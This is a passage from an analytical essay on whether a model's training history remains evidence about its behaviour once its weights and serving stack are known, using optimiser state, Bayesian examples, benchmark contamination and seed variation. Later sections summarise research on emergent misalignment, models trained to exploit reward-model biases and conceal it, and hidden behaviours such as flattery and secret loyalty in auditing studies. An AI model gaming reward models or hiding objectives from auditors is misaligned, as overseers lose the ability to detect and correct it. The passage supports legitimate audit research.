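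In this case H affects X through the published text and the search engine. H may also act through the weights, since the model wrote the search query. But an identical model with a different past, given the same question and search results on the same stack, would have the same chance of giving each possible answer.

### When history shapes the stack

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Whoever runs the model later has to use the same format for new conversations. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, and warns that without it they "will not work correctly". OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* adds that a prompt in the wrong format can lead to "cascading generation issues" and will at least make the model worse at calling outside programs.

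The problem is not specific to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) warned that the wrong format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", which an operator may not notice. Small differences can matter too. Raschka's *Why prompt templates matter* notes that an extra space or newline changes how software splits text into tokens. Some programs also add the marker for the beginning or end of a text twice, which can change the model's behaviour even though the prompt looks almost the same.

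The format used in training affects outputs by two routes. It shaped the weights, so they work better with some templates than with others, and it also leads a careful operator to choose a particular template. The second route needs an arrow from the model's history (H) to the stack (S). Suppose two operators have identical files, but only one has a note of the training format, and the other guesses wrongly. Their models will answer differently because one operator lacks that note about the model's history. If they exchange templates, the good and bad answers change places too, so the difference comes from the stack.

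The same is true of the tokenizer, the software that turns text into numbered tokens. The developer chooses the numbering before training. If the numbers were reassigned afterwards, so that the one for "cat" now stood for "tax", the weights would be almost useless. A different numbering would have worked just as well from the start, but the weights suit this one because they were trained with it. Hugging Face solved the template problem by storing the chat format with the tokenizer, so an operator who downloads the tokenizer does not need to find out separately which format the developer used in training.

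These cases also make the third line false, but they do not affect the equation in which θ, X and S together screen off H.

### When training resumes

The weights are not always enough to determine what further training will do to a model. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, define training as having memory if the next change to the weights depends on more than the current weights and the current batch of examples. In symbols, if b is the batch and Δθ the change in the weights,

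P(Δθ | θ, b, H) ≠ P(Δθ | θ, b)

One source of this memory is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Many optimisers use momentum, which means that they keep a running summary v of earlier adjustments and add it to the new one. In a simple version, with g for the slope of the error at the current weight,

new v = 0.9 × old v + g

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × new v

Suppose two copies of a model both have a weight of 1, and the next batch gives g = 0.2 for both. The stored v is 0 in the first copy, so its new v is 0.2 and its weight becomes 0.98. The stored v is 1 in the second copy, so its new v is 1.1 and its weight becomes 0.89. The copies had the same weight and were trained on the same examples, but they are now different models.

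A past adjustment loses influence on v as training continues. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give the half-life of this influence as log(0.5)/log(β), where β is the fraction of v that the optimiser keeps at each step. The half-life is about 6.6 steps with β = 0.9 and about 69 with β = 0.99. The adjustment's effect on the weights can last much longer, because a small early difference may lead training towards a different solution. Training can also depend on other stored information, such as its position in a shuffled list of examples, or a queue of earlier results that some methods use for comparison.

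To show this in the graph, let M stand for all the stored information that training uses besides the weights. H has arrows to M and to the present weights θ. M, θ and the new data each have an arrow to the later weights θ′, which have an arrow to the later output. The present weights alone therefore do not screen off history from the model's behaviour after more training. If we also include M, the update "can be history-independent by construction", as Sevetlidis and Pavlidis write. Once the new training has finished, θ′ takes the place of θ in the original graph.

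None of this affects a model whose weights stay fixed, because M is not an argument of f. It does matter to a company that downloads an open model and wants to train it further. Two models with identical weights behave alike until training resumes, but may then change differently if their optimisers resume from different stored states. A copy meant for further training therefore has to include the stored state as well.

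Some stored numbers do help produce outputs. Many image networks keep running averages of their internal numbers during training and use them afterwards to rescale new ones. These averages count as weights under the definition used here, because the network acquires them in training and they then stay fixed. Two networks with identical connections but different running averages can give different outputs, but this doesn't refute the duplicate test, because their weights differ.

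The list of things that fix an output already included retrieved documents and prompt templates. M is a new item, but it helps determine the next weights rather than an output. The argument does need a more careful conclusion, which is that history can affect a model's outputs only through its weights, its input and its stack.

### Equal scores with different weights

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows how long the effects of different training histories can last. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the same groups in the opposite order. Mutlu then reset both optimisers, so that leftover momentum could not cause any later difference, and trained both networks on all ten digits, using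 the same examples in the same order.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates of the shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard. On average, the networks in a matched pair still disagreed on 3.06% of the images.

They also differed internally. Mutlu compared the numbers that the networks produced at two layers, using a standard measure of similarity that is 1 when the two patterns agree perfectly. With k₁ and k₂ for the similarity at the two layers, the difference score is

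1 − (k₁ + k₂)/2

The average difference for the matched pairs was 0.139, where 0 would mean perfect agreement at both layers. In a longer run with five pairs, the average was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The apparent rise could be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of disappearing.

Accuracy can hide such differences because it measures how many images a network gets wrong, not which ones. After 10,000 updates, the networks in the main experiment got about 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images wrong and disagreed on about 2.7%. Two networks can disagree only on images that at least one gets wrong. If all three figures refer to the same images, the networks in a pair could have disagreed on at most about 2.9%, so they made few of the same mistakes.

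Mutlu also checked whether one order of training had taught the networks less about the digits. He kept the main part of each network fixed and trained a new final layer on its internal numbers. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average difference in accuracy between the two orders was only 0.09 points. The networks seem to have held nearly the same information about the digits, arranged differently.

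In another check, both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs of networks matched in accuracy but disagreed on 3.17% of the images, so the effect does not depend on learning different digits first. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the order of the tasks, because Mutlu did not compare networks that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the examples within each task in a different order. Such networks might have differed just as much. He also used only small networks and one simple set of pictures, so the 3% is not an estimate for language models.

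An operator who replaces one network with another of equal accuracy may therefore get different answers on some inputs. The experiment provides no evidence that training history affects output except through the weights. The paired networks had the same architecture and received the same test images, so the lasting difference between them was in their weights. If Mutlu had copied one network's weights into the other, they would have agreed on every image, whichever digits each had learned first.

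## Why history remains evidence for someone who holds the weights

Once a model's weights, input and stack are fixed, its training history has no further effect on its behaviour. But an operator who has the weights still seems right to expect worse answers in Welsh if the model was trained on almost no Welsh.

Training history can remain evidence even though the weights fix the model's behaviour, because someone can have the weights without knowing how they make the model perform. Someone who does know this can ignore the history. An operator who only has the file can't tell from its billions of numbers whether 80% or 95% of the model's answers in Welsh will be correct. In the earlier example, the operator should still expect 81.5% if Welsh was scarce in training and 93.5% if it was plentiful, just as before downloading the file.

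### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows its program can be unsure of the output for two reasons. They may not know the input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove. Or they may not have worked out the result, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, which calculation can remove without further observation. Someone with a model's weights and full stack has logical uncertainty about its output on almost every input.

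Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to the statement that certain weights, run on a certain stack, answer 80% of a certain list of questions correctly by a certain standard. If the weights, stack, questions and standard are all written out in full, the statement is a piece of arithmetic, and a perfect reasoner would already know whether it is true. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient.

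Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains the same demand in terms of bets. A person's degrees of belief are coherent if they don't commit the person to bets that lose in every possible state of the world. Arithmetic is the same in every state, so a bet against a correct sum always loses, and coherence seems to require certainty about every sum. Garber calls this result absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

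Training history can be informative to someone who has the weights for the same reason that tests are, which is that people don't know everything the weights imply. Running a model on a question is a calculation, and a logically omniscient reasoner with the weights would already know the result. If the weights screen off history for that reasoner, they screen off test results too. So anyone who argues that history is worthless to an operator who has the weights must also say that trying the model on a thousand questions is pointless.

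### Probabilities for facts that are already settled

It may still seem odd to say that a model has a 50% chance of containing a fault when the file already settles the matter. Garber approaches this through a puzzle about Einstein. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the irregularity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. If T is the theory and e the irregularity, Bayes' theorem gives

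P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

The old observation apparently cannot support the theory, although it clearly increased Einstein's confidence. Garber's explanation is that Einstein had newly learned that the theory entailed the irregularity. Similarly, an operator may have had the weights on disk for months and still learn something new about their consequences.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ian Hacking, who in 1967 proposed relaxing the law about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garber worked out a version that keeps coherence by limiting the reasoner to the few statements that matter for the problem and treating a statement such as "h entails e" as a single unit with no internal structure. A possible state of the world is then any way of marking these units true or false, and coherence requires certainty only about combinations that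 are true in every state, such as "F or not F". Garber proved that statements of entailment can then have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, apart from one trivial exception. This holds even if the reasoner must be certain of B whenever they are certain both of A and that A entails B.

Suppose a pharmacy has downloaded a model to answer customers' questions. Some models confuse two medicines with similar names. If this model has that fault, 1% of its answers would be wrong. The pharmacist thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the fault if nobody checked its training data, and a 5% chance if an expert did. The pharmacist doesn't know which happened and considers the two equally likely.

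| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked data | 25% | 25% |
| Checked data | 2.5% | 47.5% |

These figures follow the usual rules of probability and put the probability of the fault at 27.5%. If the pharmacist learns that nobody checked the data, only the first row remains, and the probability rises to 25/50 = 50%. If the pharmacist instead learns that an expert checked it, the probability falls to 2.5/50 = 5%. Given the file, one of the two columns is mathematically impossible, but the pharmacist doesn't know which.

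Garber's result allows the pharmacist to use such figures but doesn't determine what they should be. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss one rule for choosing them, which is that a reasoner with no better information should consider how often similar claims are true. Under this rule, the probability that some distant digit of π is a 7 should be about 10%. For the pharmacist, the similar claims are about other models, and training history helps determine which models count as similar. If half the models trained on unchecked data had confused the two medicines, 50% would be a reasonable figure.

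The comparison is less secure than it is for π, which has endless digits. There may be only a handful of comparable models, and people can disagree about which ones are comparable. There is also no practical general method for finding the right probability. MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, announced a paper on the subject in *New report* (2015) and said that no satisfactory theory yet existed. The algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 provably learns many patterns of this kind given unlimited time, but they describe it as "ultimately impractical".

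### How history can inform without acting on the output

Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, defend a screening-off claim: once someone has made an observation, learning that a hypothesis would explain it does not make the hypothesis more probable. They add that this assumes logical omniscience. Without that assumption, a person may not have noticed that the hypothesis logically implies the observation. Learning that the hypothesis would explain the observation may then make the hypothesis more probable by indicating that implication. If the person already knows about the implication, learning this makes no difference.

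Training history works in much the same way. Let F be the statement that the model has the fault, H its history, and K a complete account of what the weights θ imply about its answers. For a limited reasoner, it is possible that

P(F | θ, H) ≠ P(F | θ)

but once the reasoner has K as well,

P(F | θ, K, H) = P(F | θ, K)

Roche and Sober point out that a barometer's reading is still evidence of a coming storm, even though air pressure screens off the reading from the storm. Someone who has this morning's pressure written down in a script they cannot read should still look at the barometer. They also imagine that people in red vests happen to answer questions correctly more often than others. A red vest would then be evidence of a correct answer, though a theory of knowledge should not be based on vests. Training history likewise counts as evidence only because it is correlated with what the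 weights do. If developers found a reliable way to remove the confusion between the medicines after training, the news that nobody had checked the data would lose its value as evidence.

In an extreme case, history can let a limited reasoner calculate what it could otherwise only guess, while an unlimited reasoner could work out the same answer without it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short number, called the seed, into a long string of bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that cryptographers believe some generators produce strings whose next bit no efficient program can predict noticeably better than by guessing. Someone with the generator's code and a million bits of such a string would still give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. If they learned the seed, which is part of the string's history, they could calculate the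 bit exactly. An unlimited reasoner could find the seed by trying every possibility, about 10⁷⁷ of them for a 256-bit seed.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that the amount of information in an object depends on the observer's computing power. The example is much more clear-cut than any real model, because trained weights are not designed to hide their consequences and no description of a training run is as informative as a seed.

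### Two histories and a run of clean tests

The pharmacist can also test the model. Assume that without the fault it gets nothing wrong. With the fault, each answer has a 99% chance of being right, so the model passes 200 tests in a row with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13.4%. If p is the probability of the fault before testing, then after n correct answers and no wrong ones it is

p × 0.99ⁿ / (p × 0.99ⁿ + 1 − p)

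| Clean tests | Probability of the fault, unchecked data | Probability of the fault, checked data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 200 | 11.8% | 0.70% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.035% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0002% |

After 200 clean tests, the pharmacist should expect about 1,180 wrong answers per million questions if nobody checked the data, but about 70 if someone did. The weights and the test results could be identical in both cases. After 1,000 clean tests, both expected rates are below 100 per million, and few people would care about the difference.

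The odds of a fault are its probability divided by the probability that there is no fault. Before any tests, the odds are 1 with unchecked data and 1/19 with checked data. Each clean test multiplies both by 0.99, so the odds with unchecked data stay 19 times as high however long testing continues. Knowing that an expert checked the data lowers the pharmacist's odds of a fault from 1 to 1/19, which would otherwise take about 293 clean tests.

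An inspection that always finds the fault if it exists, and never raises a false alarm, would remove the difference, because the probability would become 0 or 100% whatever the history. A single wrong answer would have the same effect, since in this example only a faulty model makes mistakes. An imperfect inspection leaves some of the difference. If it has a 90% chance of finding the fault, a clean report reduces the 50% to 9.1% and the 5% to 0.5%.

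### What the tests have to be like

The most important assumption is that the test questions are a random sample of the questions customers will ask. If the pharmacist takes them from a list that mentions neither of the two medicines, a faulty model will pass as easily as a sound one, and the probability of the fault will stay at 50% or 5% however many tests the pharmacist runs. Questions from the training data can also mislead, because the model may answer them correctly from memory and still fail on new ones. Only the training history directly shows whether the test questions were in the data.

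The questions must also be independent, since the pharmacist may learn little more from 200 rewordings of one question than from a single test. Whoever marks the answers must recognise the wrong ones. The weights and stack must stay the same between testing and use, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed.

The starting figures of 50% and 5% are also assumptions, and they matter most when there are few tests. If the right figure for unchecked data were 70%, 200 clean tests would leave a probability of 23.8% instead of 11.8%. The pharmacist cannot get these figures from the file, and a developer's account of the model's training may be incomplete or false.

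### When nobody knows how rare the fault is

The calculation also assumes that the fault, if present, affects exactly 1% of answers. Usually nobody knows the rate in advance, and then history can remain important no matter how many tests the model passes. Engineers who assess safety-critical software already face this problem. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, notes that such software has to be so good that nobody expects to find faults by checking the finished product, or to see failures in use. He proposes to test a theory of certification in which assessors judge how confident they can be that the software has no faults, given the standards its developers followed, and from that derive a cautious prediction of how it will perform.

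Suppose a model has passed n tests and will now answer n more questions from the same population. Let p again be the probability of a fault before testing, and let x be the chance that a faulty model passes n tests. The probability that the next n answers are all correct is then

(1 − p + p × x²) / (1 − p + p × x)

If the fault is common, x is close to 0, and the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it is extremely rare, x is close to 1, and the fault probably won't appear in the next n answers either. The formula is lowest between these extremes. Its minimum is 82.8% when p = 50%, at an x of about 0.41, and 98.7% when p = 5%.

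These minimum values don't depend on n. After a thousand tests without a mistake, or a million, the pharmacist can be at least 82.8% confident that an equally long run of answers will be correct if nobody checked the data, and at least 98.7% confident if an expert did. In the worst case, the chance of at least one mistake is about 13 times as high with unchecked data. More tests allow predictions about longer runs, but they don't remove this difference, because a fault could always be just rare enough not to have shown up in the tests so far.

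*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) adds evidence that closely resembles training history. It combines a system's own failure-free record with the records of several similar systems built by the same process. A pharmacist could use a developer's earlier models in this way, but only if the new model came from much the same process, and AI developers change their methods often. The approach also suits software simple enough that it might have no faults. Nobody expects a general-purpose language model to answer everything correctly, so for language models the approach makes sense only for a specific fault, such as confusing the two medicines.

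### When a look at the present replaces the past

Hofmann and Mäder's *When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (October 2026) compared forecasts from a network's history with forecasts from its current state. In one of its two studies, 1,560 small networks learned mathematical functions from 13 families, training for up to 240 epochs (passes through the training data). Forecasting programs tried to predict each network's error at the end of its training. They had learned from runs on the other 12 families, so the kind of task was new to them. The table gives the average size of the programs' mistakes on a logarithmic scale.

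| Forecast based on | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current validation error, used directly as the forecast | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| A fitted model of the latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| A compact summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

The validation error is the network's error on examples it does not train on. After 12 epochs, the history forecast was 30.3% better than the validation error (90% interval 15.8% to 39.4%). Part of that advantage comes from fitting, because the history program had learned from other runs how errors tend to fall, while the validation error was used without adjustment. The history forecast was 13.1% better than the fitted model. After 48 epochs, the history forecast and the validation error were indistinguishable. Knowledge of the task also seems to matter, because history did no better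 than the fitted model when the programs had already been trained on runs from every family.

In their main study, Hofmann and Mäder predicted less far ahead. They trained small networks on 12 tasks in one of three patterns (repetitive, varied or conflicting) and then on a shared task. At four points, they trained a copy of each network for 100 updates on a new task and recorded how much its error fell. Each copy started with a fresh optimiser state, so it had no leftover momentum. One program predicted the fall from 748 measurements of the current network, and another also received a summary of the network's history. The second program's prediction error was 21.4% larger, with an interval from 91.9% larger to 8.1% smaller. They had decided beforehand that only an improvement of at least 10% would count.

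They had some reason to trust the measure, because it responded when they rescaled parts of a network in a way that changed how the network learned but not its outputs. However, only a second round with stronger rescaling met their standard. The result for history is less secure because it rests on six test histories. They calculate that reliably detecting a true 10% gain would take between 195 and 276 histories.

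Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helped only while the current state was still a poor guide to the target. This fits the pharmacist's example, but they formed the interpretation after seeing the results, and they make no claim about large models. They were also predicting how a network would learn, whereas the pharmacist wants to know how reliable a finished model is. In the forecasting study, the network changed between epoch 12 and epoch 48, so its current error became a better guide to its final error. The pharmacist is learning more about a model that stays the same. The studies are therefore at most suggestive about finished models.

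### Is the value of history only temporary?

For some networks, a sceptic would be right to say that training history is useful only until someone has tested or inspected the model properly. One small network, for example, picks the largest of four numbers. Anyone who has run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs knows exactly how accurate it is, and its training history can add nothing to that.

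For a large language model, history may remain a stopgap for a long time, because the number of possible prompts and the difficulty of proofs rule out a complete check. The rarer a fault is, the more tests it takes to replace the evidence from the history. Suppose the confusion between medicines affected one answer in 10,000 instead of one in 100. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the model has this fault would be 47.5% if the data was unchecked and 4.5% if an expert had checked it. Learning that an expert had checked the data would lower that probability as much as about 29,400 clean tests.

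History is useful as long as people cannot work out what a model's weights imply. Better inspection would make history less useful, and a method that reliably found every fault of a given kind would make it unnecessary for faults of that kind. Retraining brings the problem back, because nobody has worked out what the new weights imply. If the pharmacist installs the update, the clean tests of the old version become part of the new version's history and no longer show directly how the installed model performs.

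## What training records have shown about finished models

The pharmacist's starting figures of 50% and 5% were only an illustration. Facts about a model's training are useful evidence if they predict how the finished model behaves, and experiments looking for such a connection have produced results that vary a good deal. In most of these experiments the researchers trained the models themselves, so they knew the training history was correct. An outsider usually has only the developer's account of it.

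### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when a model was trained on the test questions. Many developers used this set of 500 programming problems, drawn from 12 public Python projects, to report progress. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, and must write a repair that passes hidden tests. Many developers train on the same public projects, so the training data may include the original repairs.

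OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests allowed only one way of writing the repair, such as using a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

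A programmer with only the description would have little chance of solving such problems. If nobody could solve any of the 82, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its working that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

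OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem, for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or details of the description word for word. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

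Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%. If 200 of the problems were in its training data, and it solved 190 of those but only 210 of the other 300, then 70% is a better estimate of how it will do on new problems, provided the two groups are equally hard. Learning what was in the training data changes the estimate, even though the weights and the score stay the same.

To make this correction, an operator has to find out which problems the model saw. OpenAI inferred this from what the models wrote, and does not report searching any training data, including its own. When a model recites a programmer's comment word for word, that is strong evidence that it has seen the comment. But a model may also benefit from text it cannot repeat, so failing to recite the comment is much weaker evidence that it hasn't seen it. With a searchable copy of the training data, an operator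 could check whether a problem was in it, at least for exact copies.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. A training record that listed only "insecure code" would therefore omit how the data presented the code, which makes a large difference to the model's behaviour.

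Researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using the original 6,000 requests for Python code, and extended it to bad advice on other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, which they attribute to how they generated the advice. Some of the answers were cartoonishly wrong, such as advice never to see a doctor, while others contained subtle errors among technical details. The subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment, although someone who read both sets of data would probably have worried more about the cartoonish one.

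Text written by people can also cause the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website. One set contained the most upvoted answers and the other the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A training record could accurately describe the first set as "highly rated chemistry answers", and most readers would find that reassuring.

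The training error, which is part of the training record, was a better guide. In most of the combinations of model and data that Zhang and colleagues tried, misalignment grew as the training error fell, so models that had learned the narrow examples better also behaved worse elsewhere. Changing the schedule that controls the size of each adjustment to the weights did not produce a model that learned the examples equally well but behaved much better.

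The misalignment also varied by question, with average scores ranging from 73 to 99 on a scale where higher scores mean less harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions would get more harmful answers from the internal numbers each question had produced in the model before fine-tuning. A statistical procedure trained on other questions could use these numbers to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. The original model therefore contained information about the fine-tuned model's faults, but not enough to replace testing.

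Operators can use a training record mainly to decide what to test. Someone installing a programming assistant would not normally test it on medical questions, but should if its developer fine-tuned it on insecure code. The record does not show how often the assistant will give bad answers. It would also have been much less useful in 2024, when most readers would have expected only insecure code. Readers now know to expect worse because researchers tested finished models.

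### An audit with and without the data

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic examined the value of training data more directly in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents about some 50 of these biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or quote a country's population. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

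Three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, an article from the United Nations University. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the other teams' success largely to having samples of the training data.

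The result alone does not establish this, because the fourth team lacked access to the model's internal workings as well as its data. The sample is also very small. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team.

We learn more from the successful teams' methods. UNU reports that sparse autoencoders led auditors to the invented documents even when searching the data by meaning had missed them. In other cases the search worked about as well. Anthropic had trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, so a team with only the weights could not have built the same tool.

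AI agents can repeat an exercise like this without remembering the answer from earlier attempts, which people cannot do. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting with the model, inspecting its internals and searching its training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agents' success. But Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar case.

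Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the audited model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it along with its data. Two prompting methods had revealed information about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original audited model, but they revealed almost nothing in the new one. An ordinary autoencoder, not trained on the invented documents, found a feature that was active when the model exploited the biases. In the unmodified Llama model, however, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. Nobody has tested whether an auditor who did not already know the objective would recognise the feature's significance.

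Training history can also help people judge how much an audit is worth. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the rest from example conversations. An AI investigator with ordinary chat tools found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with its best additional tool, which had another model write many text openings for the audited model to continue.

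The success rate differed greatly between the two kinds of training. With the best tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58.0%, so the rate for models that had learned from conversations must have been about 31%. If a model has a 20% chance of having such a behaviour before any audit, the formula for clean searches given earlier puts the chance after an audit that finds nothing at about 4% for a model trained on documents and about 15% for one trained on conversations. This gives only a rough idea of the difference, because the formula assumes no false alarms and this investigator always offered ten guesses. An auditor who knew how the developer had trained the model would still have good reason to trust a clean report more if the training had used documents.

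There is no general measurement of how much a training record adds to other kinds of access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied an auditor's access to a model's internal numbers, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own detection program. More queries and a larger program mattered most for estimating unfairness between groups, while internal access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false response. The "data" in the title are queries to the model, not its training data. The paper suggests that others could extend the method to documentation and logs.

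### One recipe, many models

Even a complete training recipe (the architecture, data, objective and settings) may be little help in understanding a particular model if two runs of it produce different behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test.

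They then tried sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs that differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random grouping of training examples into batches. Someone who knew only the recipe and the ordinary test score could not have predicted how well a given model would do on these sentences.

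Here the weights contained information that the recipe lacked. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted the 100 models by their position in the "loss landscape", a map of the error that each possible set of weights would produce. The models fell into two basins, which are regions of low error separated by higher error. Models in one basin used the grammar of a sentence, while models in the other treated the sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Sorting by basin gave almost the same groups as sorting by accuracy on the difficult sentences.

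The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training recipe is underspecified when it can produce several models that satisfy the training objective equally well but behave differently on new kinds of input.

Recent systems can still behave differently when only the random seed changes. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six random seeds, starting from identical weights and using the same 460 hours of recordings. On held-out recordings of the same type, the six versions' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different set of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the first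 test did worst.

The seed also affected how fairly the recogniser treated different speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group, and their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six versions. The margin of error that researchers normally report for a single version was 1.76 points wide. More training data reduced the effect of the seed without removing it. Ginjala and colleagues used 30 measures of fairness to compare the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses sound. The seed mattered more than compression on 23 measures with 460 hours of recordings, but on 6 with 960 hours of more varied recordings.

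This may be less of a problem in larger language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then less alike, and only the larger ones became more alike again later. Even in the larger models, the probabilities converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones, so answers that involve rare words, such as names of medicines, may still vary with the seed.

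Training records are better at predicting what a recipe produces on average than how a single model will turn out. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors like those psychologists find in people. Individual scores varied with the seed, but the averages correlated strongly with the scores of a fully fine-tuned model. Averages help a developer choose between recipes, but they don't show an operator how one particular set of weights behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares four kinds of access for auditors and finds that only access to the trained model itself avoids this problem, though auditors often need other access as well.

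A complete record would include the seed, but nobody could tell from a developer's use of seed 1234 rather than 2222 whether the model understands word order. Someone with the data, code and hardware could use the seed to train the model again, but they would only get another copy of the weights and still would not know whether the model understands word order.

### A trait in harmless-looking data

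In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Unlike in the cases above, inspecting the data is not enough to explain what the model learned. One model, the teacher, has a trait such as a love of cats. It writes something unrelated, usually lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a second model, the student, to imitate the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it is more likely than before to choose a cat. This happens despite the filtering, which removed between 23% and 38% of the number data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

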